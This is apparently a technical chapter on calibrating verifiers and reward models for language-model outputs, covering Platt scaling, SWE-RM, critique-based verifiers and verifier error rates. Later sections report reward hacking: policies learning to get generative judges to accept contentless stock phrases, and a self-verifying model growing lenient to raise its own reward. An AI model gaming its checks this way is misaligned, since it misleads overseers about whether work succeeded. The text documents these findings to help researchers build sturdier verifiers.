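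In programming, the more serious problem is weak tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public sets of coding tasks, in which 25–28.5% of the audited tasks had tests that accepted at least one wrong solution. The same wrong program passes the same tests every time, so sampling more solutions gives the verifier more examples of it labelled "correct" rather than averaging the error away.

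### Why a preference score has no zero point

Reward models usually learn from comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

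Here r is the score, and the training loss is −log σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), with y₁ the answer that the person preferred. Now add any number c(x) that depends only on the prompt to both scores. The difference becomes

[r(x,y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x,y₂) + c(x)] = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)

The constant c(x) cancels, so the loss does not change. Training therefore does not determine c(x), which can differ for every prompt. The two sets of scores below fit the same comparisons equally well.

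| Prompt | Answer | Scores, version 1 | Scores, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | wrong | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | wrong | 5 | 0 |

Both versions give the right answer a probability of σ(2) = 0.88 of being preferred. But in version 1, the wrong answer to prompt 2 scores higher than the right answer to prompt 1. Across all four answers, the AUROC is 0.75 for version 1 and 1 for version 2. The two versions are equally good for picking the best answer to a single prompt, but version 1 is much worse for an expert who reviews outputs from different tasks, starting with the lowest scores. The expert would read the right answer to prompt 1 before the wrong answer to prompt 2.

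A reward model uses the same network for every prompt, so the constants in its scores for different prompts won't be completely arbitrary, but the loss doesn't tie them to correctness. Statisticians usually set the zero point by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, requires the scores to sum to zero. This makes the solution unique, but a score of zero doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being correct.

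A better remedy is to compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that nothing in the theory restricts comparisons to a single prompt, and argues that mixing prompts can also make annotations more consistent, because the differences in quality tend to be larger. If enough comparisons link all the prompts, only one constant remains unknown instead of one per prompt. But the scores would still measure preference rather than correctness. When both answers are wrong, one still wins the comparison, and people may prefer a well-written wrong answer to a poorly written correct one.

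The raw scores can be far from probabilities. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a reward model whose scores, passed through σ, implied a probability of 0.90 where the true rate was 0.47. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that applications that need calibrated confidence have to add a separate calibration step.

### Turning a score into a probability

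The simplest calibration step is *Platt scaling*, which fits a curve with two parameters to a set of labelled outputs:

p = σ(a·s + b)

Here s is the verifier's score on an unbounded scale. If the verifier returns a number v between 0 and 1, its log-odds, log(v/(1 − v)), can serve as s. The slope a stretches or compresses the scores, and b shifts them all up or down. The fitted a and b are the values that minimise cross-entropy on the labelled outputs.

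Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted both parameters on 1,024 labelled solutions to mathematical problems, for two verifiers built from the same 27-billion-parameter language model. One verifier used a specially trained scoring head, and its fit gave a = 1.036 and b = −0.556. The other used the language model's ordinary next-token probabilities, and its fit gave a = 0.718 and b = −0.799.

A raw score of 0.80 has log-odds of 1.386. For the verifier with the trained head, the calculation is 1.036 × 1.386 − 0.556 = 0.880, and σ(0.880) = 0.71. The same formula gives the other values in the table.

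| Raw score | After Platt scaling, trained head | After Platt scaling, next-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

If an expert wanted to skip checking an output only if it had at least a 70% chance of being correct, a raw score of 0.80 would be high enough from one verifier but not from the other.

The labelled outputs must be separate from the verifier's training data. *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) explains that if a model has learned to separate its training examples perfectly, a curve fitted to those examples becomes a jump from 0 to 1, and every new output gets a probability near one extreme. Platt's method also guards slightly against overfitting by replacing the targets 1 and 0 with (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and 1/(N₋ + 2), where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of correct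 and incorrect examples. For 80 correct and 20 incorrect outputs, the targets are 0.988 and 0.045.

Platt scaling works only if a curve of this shape fits the verifier's errors. *Isotonic regression* drops that assumption and requires only that the probability never decreases as the score rises. A common algorithm for it works as follows:

1. Sort the labelled outputs by score, and give each one its own label, 0 or 1, as a starting probability.
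2. Wherever an output has a higher probability than the next one up, merge the two and give both their average.
3. Repeat with the merged groups until the probabilities never fall as the score rises.

In the earlier AUROC example of ten invented outputs, the three with the lowest scores are all incorrect, so isotonic regression gives them a probability of 0. The three with the highest scores are all correct and get 1. The four in between are out of order, so they share a probability of 0.5. The example also shows the danger of using few labels, because isotonic regression assigns a probability of 1 to a whole range of scores based on only three outputs.

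Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared Platt scaling and isotonic regression on eight datasets, with between 32 and 8,192 labels. Platt scaling gave a lower squared error when there were fewer than about 200 to 1,000 labels, depending on the model. With 1,000 or more labels, isotonic regression was always at least as good. They tested small classifiers on tabular data, so these numbers are only a rough guide for language models. They also found that refitting could make predictions worse when the model was already well calibrated and there were few labels.

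When Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the fit from mathematics to programming answers, the trained-head verifier had an ECE of 0.142. Refitting on 100 labelled programming answers reduced the ECE to 0.090, which is still far from accurate.

Neither method can improve a poor ranking. Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps every pair of outputs in the same order. Agnihotri and Kapoor used 100 labelled solutions to recalibrate the next-token verifier's scores for single reasoning steps. Its ECE fell from 0.211 to 0.015 and its Brier score from 0.122 to 0.058, while its AUROC stayed at 0.940.

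*Probability calibration*, from the guide to the widely used software library scikit-learn, warns that isotonic regression can change the AUROC slightly because it creates ties. In the example with ten outputs, the AUROC rises from 0.88 to 0.92 because three pairs in the wrong order and one in the right order become ties, and each tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair. This increase reflects no new information from the verifier, and because four outputs now have the same score, the expert can't use the scores to decide which of them to read first.

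Platt scaling applies the same shift b to every output, so it can give a reward model a single missing zero point but not a different one for each prompt. In version 1 of the preference example, no increasing function of the score can rank the right answer to prompt 1 above the wrong answer to prompt 2.

### Training verifiers for software agents

Shum and colleagues trained an outcome verifier, SWE-RM, for software agents, which fix reported bugs by reading files, running commands and editing code over many turns. They call it a reward model, but it is an outcome verifier in the sense used here because it learns from labels of success and failure. The labels come from tests that failed before the fix and should pass after it. SWE-RM reads the full log of a session along with the final code change, and answers YES or NO. The score is P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)), where P is the probability the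 model gives to each word.

The researchers collected over 400,000 sessions, of which about 100,000 were usable for training. To reduce label errors, they removed problems that no session had solved, because their tests were often too strict or their descriptions too vague. This probably also removed some problems that were just hard.

The ratio of successful to failed sessions in the training data had a large effect on calibration but little effect on ranking. The table shows results for verifiers trained on different ratios and tested on sessions from two policies, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max.

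| Successful : failed | AUROC, Flash | ECE, Flash | AUROC, Max | ECE, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.080 | 0.755 | 0.121 |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.132 | 0.734 | 0.157 |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.235 | 0.736 | 0.371 |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.185 | 0.742 | 0.299 |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.349 | 0.738 | 0.541 |

A likely reason is that the verifier learns how common success is in its training data. At a ratio of 1:8, one session in nine succeeds, whereas Max solves 67% of the test problems. If that were the only difference, adding log(0.67/0.33) − log(1/8) = 2.79 to the log-odds of every score would correct the error, turning a score of 0.5 into 0.94. This is Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = 2.79, so a modest number of labels could probably remove much of the error.

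With 500 training examples, the ECE was 0.481, about seven times as high as with 100,000. Using more than 25,000 examples brought little improvement in picking the best of several attempts.

It was less clear whose sessions to train on. The researchers compared verifiers trained on the judged policy's own sessions, on Claude Sonnet 4's sessions, and on a mixture. The mixture gave the best AUROC for both policies, which fits the earlier finding that a predictor trained on many models' records can beat one trained on a single model's. Training on a policy's own sessions didn't reliably give accurate probabilities. It produced the best-calibrated verifier for Max (an ECE of 0.067, against 0.082 for the mixture) but the worst-calibrated of the three for Flash (0.148, against 0.033 for the mixture).

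Some outputs are too long for a verifier to read. Only 12.5% of the sessions fitted into a verifier with a 32,000-token limit, compared with 99.5% at 128,000 tokens. A screening system would have to send an output that was too long to score to an expert or let it pass unchecked.

The final version of SWE-RM had an AUROC of 0.783 and an ECE of 0.051 on Flash's sessions. An earlier verifier called SWE-Gym ranked them almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.776, but was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.223. Flash solved 51.6% of the problems with one attempt, 62.0% when SWE-RM picked from 32 attempts, and 51.2% when SWE-Gym did. A verifier can rank attempts well on average and still pick badly if it gives a few failed attempts the highest scores.

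### Calibration when the score is a reward

Shum and colleagues also used verifiers' scores as rewards for training a policy. They began with the two early verifiers described above, which were almost equally good at picking outputs. The policy improved smoothly with the better-calibrated verifier, but training with the other became unstable and eventually collapsed.

In the main experiment, the best reward combined SWE-RM's score with test results. A policy trained on it solved 54.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, compared with 51.8% for a policy trained on test results alone. Training on SWE-RM's score alone gave faster progress at first but weaker results later. On four other benchmarks, policies trained only on SWE-RM's score solved between 19% and 33% of the tasks, compared with between 10% and 21% for policies trained on a poorly calibrated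 verifier's score.

These results don't isolate the effect of calibration, because the poorly calibrated verifier also had a lower AUROC and was trained on 5,000 Claude sessions from a single data source. However, Shum and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why calibration should matter.

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each output y changes the policy's parameters in the direction g(y) that makes y more likely, multiplied by the reward. Let c be 1 if the output is really correct and 0 if not. The average update would ideally be E[c·g(y)], but with the verifier's score as the reward it is E[v·g(y)]. The researchers attribute the difference to calibration error:

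bias = E[(v − E[c | v])·g(y)]

The term E[c | v] is the share of correct outputs among those with score v. If the verifier is calibrated, this share equals v, so the bias is zero. Shum and colleagues conclude that a calibrated verifier gives the same average update as knowing whether each output is correct.

That conclusion is too strong, because the formula leaves out part of the difference. In full,

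E[(v − c)·g(y)] = E[(v − E[c | v])·g(y)] + E[(E[c | v] − c)·g(y)]

Calibration removes only the first term on the right. The last term depends on differences between outputs that have the same score, and it disappears if v is the true probability of correctness for each output. For example, suppose a policy uses two methods equally often, one correct 60% of the time and the other 50%. The update towards the better method is proportional to the difference between their scores.

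| Verifier | Score, better method | Score, worse method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| Overrates only the worse method | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Overrates both equally | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Gives both the same score | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

The policy learns nothing from the verifier that gives both methods 0.55, even though that verifier is perfectly calibrated. Miscalibration harms training only when it favours some outputs over others, so the policy still learns exactly what it should from the verifier that overrates both methods by 0.2. Halving every score of a calibrated verifier makes it miscalibrated but cuts the variance of the updates to a quarter, which contradicts Shum and colleagues' further claim that miscalibration always makes the updates noisier.

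Their training method makes uniform errors even less important. It samples 16 attempts at each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the verifier's score is the only reward, adding the same amount to all 16 scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, has no effect. Overconfidence of that kind therefore can't explain why the poorly calibrated verifier did so much damage. The damage must come from errors that differ between attempts at the same problem, which can also result in poor ranking.

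Screening has no such correction. If every score is 0.2 too high, an expert who skips checking outputs scored above 0.8 will miss some with only about a 60% chance of being correct, even though the same scores could train a policy well.

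## Verifiers that write out their reasoning before judging

A generative verifier can check an output step by step in writing before it gives a verdict. Writing this check, or *critique*, lets the verifier use more computation on each output and produces reasoning that an expert can read. It also makes it harder to obtain the probability that the output is correct, because once a language model has written an argument that a solution is wrong, it usually gives the word "No" a probability close to 1, even if the argument is weak.

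### The original method

Zhang and colleagues introduced the approach in 2024. In the simplest version, a language model takes as input a task, a solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Fine-tuning trains it to answer "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones. The loss is the ordinary next-token loss, which for a one-word answer is cross-entropy. The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes".

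This version needs no scoring head, so the model can still write text. The reasoning version uses that ability:

1. The verifier writes a critique c of the solution.
2. It then answers the yes-or-no question, and its score is P(Yes | x, y, c).
3. It repeats both steps with K fresh critiques, and the final score is the average:

v = (1/K) Σ P(Yes | x, y, cᵢ)

Zhang and colleagues used K = 32. They call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts.

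The verifier needs example critiques to learn from. For string puzzles, such as sorting words, a program generated them. For the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote them, given a correct solution for reference, and the researchers kept those whose verdict matched the label. This filter is weak when the model has no correct solution to refer to, because a critique with a guessed verdict passes half the time. Training on several critiques per solution helped, perhaps because it reduced the effect of mistakes in any one critique.

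The full loss has a second part:

loss = loss on verdicts and critiques + λ · loss on correct solutions

The second term, weighted by λ, trains the verifier to write correct solutions itself. Including it improved verification on every task, but weighting it too heavily hurt performance.

### What the critiques add

The main comparison was with *discriminative* verifiers, which output a score directly, like the outcome verifier of Cobbe and colleagues. Both kinds learned only from grade-school arithmetic. The table shows the share of problems solved in four mathematical subjects when each verifier picked from 32 solutions.

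| Subject | One attempt, no verifier | Discriminative | Generative, with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The advantage is larger in the subjects furthest from the training data. Without critiques, the generative verifier was about as good as the discriminative one or slightly better, so most of the gain came from the reasoning.

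In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the generative verifier caught an error that the discriminative verifier missed. Two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both, and the solution charged for only one. The discriminative verifier scored the solution 0.999 and the generative verifier scored it 0.0015. For a solution with an algebra slip, the scores were 0.827 and 0.438 respectively. The generative score is an average over 32 critiques, so 0.438 probably means that many of them missed the slip, but it is low enough to send the solution to an expert under most cut-offs.

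Later work suggests that the "Yes" readout can be useful even without a critique. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (*Beyond Solver Verdicts*, 2026) trained verifiers to judge whether a problem's translation into formal logic means the same as a reference translation that the verifier can't see. With the same labels for whole outputs, reading the probability of "Yes" gave an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.920 for a newly added classification head. They suggest that a randomly initialised head can disrupt what the model has already learned.

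### The probability of the verdict word

Zhang and colleagues average over many critiques because a single critique tends to determine the verdict. Suppose a verifier gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99 after 70% of its critiques of some output, and 0.01 after the other 30%. The average is about 0.70, but any single critique gives either 0.99 or 0.01. The verifier's uncertainty is in which critique it writes, so the probability of "Yes" after a single critique doesn't reflect it.

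Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that when GPT-4o rated single responses, reasoning first reduced the standard deviation of its rating distribution from 0.103 to 0.039, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The loss of spread also harmed the judgments of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose average rating identified the response that people preferred in 79.3% of pairs without reasoning and 72.7% with it. Reasoning usually did help the smaller models when they had to name the better of two responses directly. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes the verdict word after written reasoning as a transcription of a commitment the model has already made.

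In *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini checked claims and summaries against source documents. It assigned its verdict word a probability above 0.999 in at least 99.4% of cases. On three public datasets, this probability predicted whether the verdict was right no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.371, 0.523 and 0.511. It did much better on some of the researchers' in-house tasks, with AUROCs from 0.602 to 0.995, so developers need to test it on their own task.

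Token probabilities may also be unavailable. According to Qi and colleagues, as of March 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did not provide them, and OpenAI's reasoning models did not provide them while reasoning was switched on.

### Counting votes

Without token probabilities, a developer can still run the verifier K times and use the share of critiques that end in "Yes". If the verifier accepts an output with probability q on each run, this share has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/K). For q = 0.9, the numbers are:

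| Critiques (K) | Smallest step in the score | Standard error | Chance of a unanimous "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.150 | 66% |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.075 | 19% |
| 32 | 0.031 | 0.053 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.030 | below 0.01% |

If a verifier rejects an output in 10% of its critiques on average, there is still an almost one in five chance that 16 critiques will all accept it. If the policy is usually right, a large share of its outputs will tie at 16 out of 16. Averaging the probabilities of "Yes" breaks some ties, but it adds little when those probabilities are all close to 0 or 1. Sampling more critiques reduces the noise, but each additional vote takes a lot of compute when the critiques are long.

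A larger problem is that more votes give a more precise estimate of q, the verifier's tendency to accept the output, which may differ from the chance that the output is correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) builds this into a model of repeated verification, in which each output has its own acceptance rate and repeated calls are independent only given that rate. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer once, it is likely to accept it again.

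A hypothetical verifier accepts correct outputs 90% of the time, convincing wrong outputs 90% of the time, and clumsy wrong outputs 20% of the time. Half of the wrong outputs are convincing. With unlimited votes on each output, the share of accepting votes is 0.9 for correct and convincing wrong outputs, and 0.2 for clumsy wrong ones.

| Of 1,000 outputs | 500 correct | 900 correct |
|---|---|---|
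| Correct outputs with a share of 0.9 | 500 | 900 |
| Wrong outputs with a share of 0.9 | 250 | 50 |
| Chance that an output with a share of 0.9 is correct | 67% | 95% |
| Chance that an output with a share of 0.2 is correct | 0% | 0% |

The same vote share of 0.9 overestimates the probability of a correct output for the weaker policy and underestimates it for the stronger one, and collecting more votes fixes neither error. Fitting a map from vote share to probability on labelled outputs corrects both errors, as with any other score. Platt scaling also requires a small adjustment to unanimous vote shares, because their log-odds are infinite. One option is to replace k/K, the share of "Yes" votes, with (k + 1)/(K + 2), which turns 16 out of 16 into 0.94.

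Real judges behave much like the invented one on some tasks. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B. On MATH-500, a subset of MATH, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges split more evenly on wrong answers, and the same change cut the acceptance rate for those answers by a quarter. These votes came from eight different models, and repeated votes from a single model would probably be even more alike.

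Some systems reject an output if even one review objects. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) applies this rule to eight reviews of each proof. If each review has an independent 30% chance of spotting an error, at least one of the eight will spot it 94% of the time. But if each review also has a 5% chance of objecting to a correct proof, the rule rejects 34% of correct proofs. The paper therefore includes a protocol for comparing the decisions with human labels, and it samples proofs with exactly one objection separately because a single vote decides them.

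### Asking for a rating

A verifier can also state its confidence as a number, which takes one run and works with any model. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compared stated confidence with the vote share over ten runs. The judges read two responses, one correct and one incorrect, reasoned in writing and chose one. The table gives the ECE of their confidence in that choice. The J1 models are versions fine-tuned for judging.

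| Judge | Stated confidence | Vote share, 10 runs | Probe of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.174 | 0.170 | 0.075 |
| Llama 70B | 0.131 | 0.208 | 0.025 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.108 | 0.145 | 0.028 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.213 | 0.260 | 0.069 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.074 | 0.144 | 0.018 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.105 | 0.130 | 0.039 |

For five of the six judges, confidence estimated from ten votes was worse calibrated than a single stated confidence. The last column shows results from a linear probe on the judge's activations after the critique. The probe was trained on labelled verdicts, which partly explains its lead. On an easier, unfamiliar benchmark, stated confidence was better calibrated than the probes, which were underconfident. Its ECE was between 0.007 and 0.078, compared with between 0.067 and 0.190 for the probes.

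ECE alone may understate the value of the votes, because forecasts that stay near the average accuracy can score well on it. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) examined models' confidence in their own answers to 842 questions, not verifiers' verdicts. Agreement among ten samples had a higher (worse) ECE than stated confidence. But its *resolution*, which measures how much accuracy differs between outputs with different scores, was twice as high, and it had the best Brier score. Even after recalibration, stated confidence stayed close to the average accuracy and never went above 0.5 in nine of the ten settings.

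A rating can carry more information if the developer reads the model's probabilities for all possible ratings. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks an untrained judge for a rating on a 20-point scale, then averages the 20 possible ratings, weighting each by its probability. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, using all 20 probabilities instead of one raised the share of pairs in which the successful attempt received the higher rating from 73.1% to 77.5%. Averaging 16 repeated evaluations instead of using one raised that share from 74.7% to 77.4%.

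Kwok and colleagues describe the resulting comparisons as better calibrated, but their evidence is about ranking. They rescale the ratings to between 0 and 1 and apply the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference between two attempts' ratings. Even if one attempt gets the top rating and the other gets the bottom one, the formula gives only a σ(1) = 0.73 chance that the first is better. Anyone using these numbers as probabilities would have to recalibrate them first.

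The critique itself is another source of evidence. Qi and colleagues extract signals from the text:

- the share of reasoning steps that agree with the final verdict
- the balance between supported and unsupported claims
- the share of quotations that really appear in the source document

A logistic regression combines these with simple features such as length and hedging words. On the three datasets where the verdict word was uninformative, it achieved AUROCs of 0.717, 0.737 and 0.910. With GPT-5.4-mini on three of the in-house tasks, where 83% to 88% of verdicts were right, the ECE was 0.041 to 0.063. Sending the least certain 18% to 23% of verdicts to a person would have caught 71% to 88% of the errors.

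The method depends on the critique contradicting itself when the verdict is wrong, but often it doesn't. In 59% of the wrong verdicts on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, at least 80% of the reasoning steps agreed with the verdict. A verifier that makes the same error throughout its critique won't contradict itself. The judges also had the source document to check against, which a verifier of a mathematical proof does not.

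### Training on correct verdicts

Training a verifier to imitate example critiques limits it to the quality of those examples. Reinforcement learning removes that limit by letting the verifier write its own critiques and rewarding it when its verdict is right. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), a paper on verifiers of images, warns that a verifier can get much of this reward by guessing or following superficial patterns, because the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning.

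The reward also distorts vote shares, for the same reason as the absolute-error loss discussed earlier. If an output has a 60% chance of being correct given the evidence available to the verifier, "Yes" gets a higher average reward than "No". Training therefore pushes the verifier towards a unanimous "Yes" on such outputs, even though 40% of them are wrong. To preserve the uncertainty, the verifier has to give a probability, and the reward has to score that probability with a proper scoring rule.

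Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, came close to this design with what they call an explanatory verifier. It reads a problem and two candidate answers, reasons about them, and rates each from 0 (surely wrong) to 10 (surely right). The reward for a rating r is

log p̂ if the answer is correct, log(1 − p̂) if it is wrong, where p̂ = 0.1 + 0.08r

The total is the sum over the two answers. The formula keeps p̂ between 0.1 and 0.9 so that the logarithm does not become extreme. The verifier started as Qwen3-8B and trained for 240 steps on mathematics, then for 120 on a mixture of mathematics and programming. The mathematical part had 3,634 pairs of answers to 628 questions. Garg and colleagues needed reliable labels, so they removed proofs and kept only questions with a single numerical answer.

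Before training, the ratings were almost useless as probabilities. Most were 10, and about half of the answers were correct at every rating level. After training, the ratings covered more of the scale, and the share of correct answers rose with the rating and came much closer to the line for perfect calibration. Garg and colleagues show this in charts and don't give an ECE, so the improvement is hard to compare with the figures for other verifiers.

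The reward also makes r/10 the wrong probability to read from a rating r. The expected reward is highest when p̂ equals the true probability, so an answer with a 60% chance of being correct should get a rating of 6.25, one with an 80% chance should get 8.75, and anything at 90% or above should get 10. Converting the ratings with 0.1 + 0.08r corrects the middle of the scale. But answers with a 90% and a 99% chance of being correct both get a 10, and an expert screening an accurate policy would most need to tell those apart.

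The training algorithm could also push ratings towards the extremes. Garg and colleagues used GRPO, which in its standard form divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, as Shum and colleagues' training method did. All the attempts in a group rate the same answers, with the same labels. After the division, slightly raising the rating of a correct answer therefore counts about as much as slightly lowering the rating of a wrong one, whatever the sizes of the original rewards. If 60% of similar-looking answers are correct, training raises the rating more often than it lowers it, so the rating should drift towards 10 instead of settling at 6.25. The trained verifier's broad spread of ratings suggests that this drift was not dominant after 360 steps, but longer training could make it worse. For a time the ratings failed in a different way and bunched around 5. Garg and colleagues attributed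 this to problems that were too hard for the length limit, so they doubled the limit and removed the hardest problems.

### When every candidate is wrong

The explanatory verifier is given two answers at once, which helps it find where they diverge. Unlike a preference model, it can reject both, because each answer gets its own rating and reward. At the start of training it gave high ratings to almost every answer, so it rarely recognised when both were wrong. During training, its accuracy rose steadily on these pairs and on pairs with one or two correct answers.

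A policy's errors tend to repeat. When Qwen3-8B failed a problem in all 16 attempts, it often kept giving the same wrong answer, which a majority vote would then choose with apparent confidence. Garg and colleagues instead had the verifier rate two answers and asked for more only if it judged both wrong. This was more accurate than majority voting when few attempts were allowed and about as accurate when many were, and it used between a third as many tokens and the same number.

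The paired design has drawbacks for screening because the policy has to answer every task twice, and the rating of one answer may depend on the other answer shown beside it.

Two later methods use verifiers' judgments to train the policy. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) has a policy revise its answers in response to a fixed verifier's criticism and rewards it for the final answer. This training also improved the policy's first attempts. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses one model as both policy and verifier and averages several verdicts into each reward. The shared model can therefore raise its own reward by becoming more lenient, a problem that a separate verifier is meant to avoid. To counter this, the method keeps training the verifier on labelled examples and penalises "Yes" verdicts on failing items.

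### Accepting answers with no content

Generative judges have a weakness that discriminative verifiers seem largely to avoid. Some of them accept a response that contains no answer at all, such as a single punctuation mark or a stock phrase that would normally introduce some reasoning. In the studies collected in *Checking the Checkers*, the average rate of false acceptance on such responses varied greatly between models:

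| Judge | Contentless responses accepted |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% |
| o1 | 6.0% |

The worst single case was 95.1%, and larger judges were not reliably safer. Another study in the survey found that simple patterns fooled generative verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases, whether or not they had been fine-tuned, while discriminative verifiers resisted them. Most of this evidence comes from judges that compare a response with a reference answer. These judges accepted empty responses even though they had the right answer, so there is no obvious reason a verifier without it would be better protected. A policy can also discover the weakness on its own during training. In one run against a susceptible judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became the same stock phrase.

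The most direct remedy is to train the judge on truncated responses labelled incorrect. This reduced false acceptance of the known triggers to 0.1%, but only in tests on fixed outputs. Another study searched for a judge's weak spots, fine-tuned the judge on them and then trained policies against it. The fine-tuning cut the average number of false acceptances per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. A new search still found triggers that the repaired judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

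A simple program that checks whether an output contains an answer would stop the crudest cases before they reach the verifier, but it would miss a trigger added to an otherwise normal wrong answer. Realistic additions of this kind produced false acceptance rates of 27.5% to 58% in Llama-based judges and at most 23% in Qwen- and Gemma-based ones.

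## Which errors a separate verifier misses

An answer with no content is easy to catch once someone looks for it, but most wrong outputs are complete, plausible answers. A verifier tends to miss these because a capable model's errors are hard to see and because the verifier may make the same mistakes.

### Strong policies make less visible errors

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, both to solve problems and to verify solutions. They took 2,347 mathematical problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language from 12 benchmarks. Each model attempted each problem 64 times. The verifiers, which had no special training in verification, then judged eight of those solutions, half of them correct where possible. They wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

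TPR was above 0.7 for most pairs of models and approached 1 for the strongest policies. TNR fell as policies got stronger, for nearly every verifier in all three domains. The drop described earlier, from 0.68 on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to 0.17 on Qwen3-32B's, is one example.

Verifiers miss more errors from strong policies even when the problems are the same. Zhou and colleagues measured the true negative rate (TNR) only on problems that every policy got wrong at least once, and took one wrong solution per problem from each policy. The difference in TNR therefore came from the errors themselves, and not from strong policies failing only on harder problems.

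GPT-4.1-mini searched 98,782 wrong solutions for self-contradictions, basic slips in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. These surface errors became rarer as policies became more capable. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to find the probability that two numbers, each drawn from the first six primes, have an even sum. It wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the solution. A strong policy is more likely to overlook a case at the start and reason consistently from there. Its solution then contains no contradiction, so the verifier has to detect the missing case.

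Wrong answer keys could explain a little of the fall in TNR. When the key is wrong, a strong policy's correct answer counts as an error, and the verifier lowers its measured TNR by rightly accepting it. But three quarters of Qwen3-32B's supposedly wrong solutions would have to be correct for the true TNR on its errors to be 0.68.

The trend also held for a 235-billion-parameter model, for two models that reason at length before judging, and for two other prompts, one of which told the verifier to solve the problem first. The long-reasoning verifiers caught more errors on easy problems than on hard ones, while the others showed no clear pattern. The long-reasoning verifiers could therefore be less useful in practice than in this comparison, because a strong policy's errors are mostly on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues compared finished models, so they didn't test whether TNR also falls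 as a single policy improves during training.

A larger verifier helped little more than a smaller one when the policy was strong. Discarding the solutions the verifier rejected raised the policy's accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points, and GPT-4o did little better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

### Correct answers rejected on hard problems

Problem difficulty mainly affected the true positive rate (TPR), the share of correct answers that verifiers accept. *Checking the Checkers* reports that verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Verifiers often work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are checking. On hard problems their own answer is often wrong, so they reject a correct one.

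GPT-4o, acting as a verifier, rejected a correct solution to a puzzle about two bags that each hold five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. Bob picks from six balls, two of which would make the bags match again, so the answer is 1/3. GPT-4o agreed that two of the six balls would work but concluded that the answer should be 1/5. When Zhou and colleagues checked GPT-4o's false rejections on hard problems, they found that 39.1% contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution.

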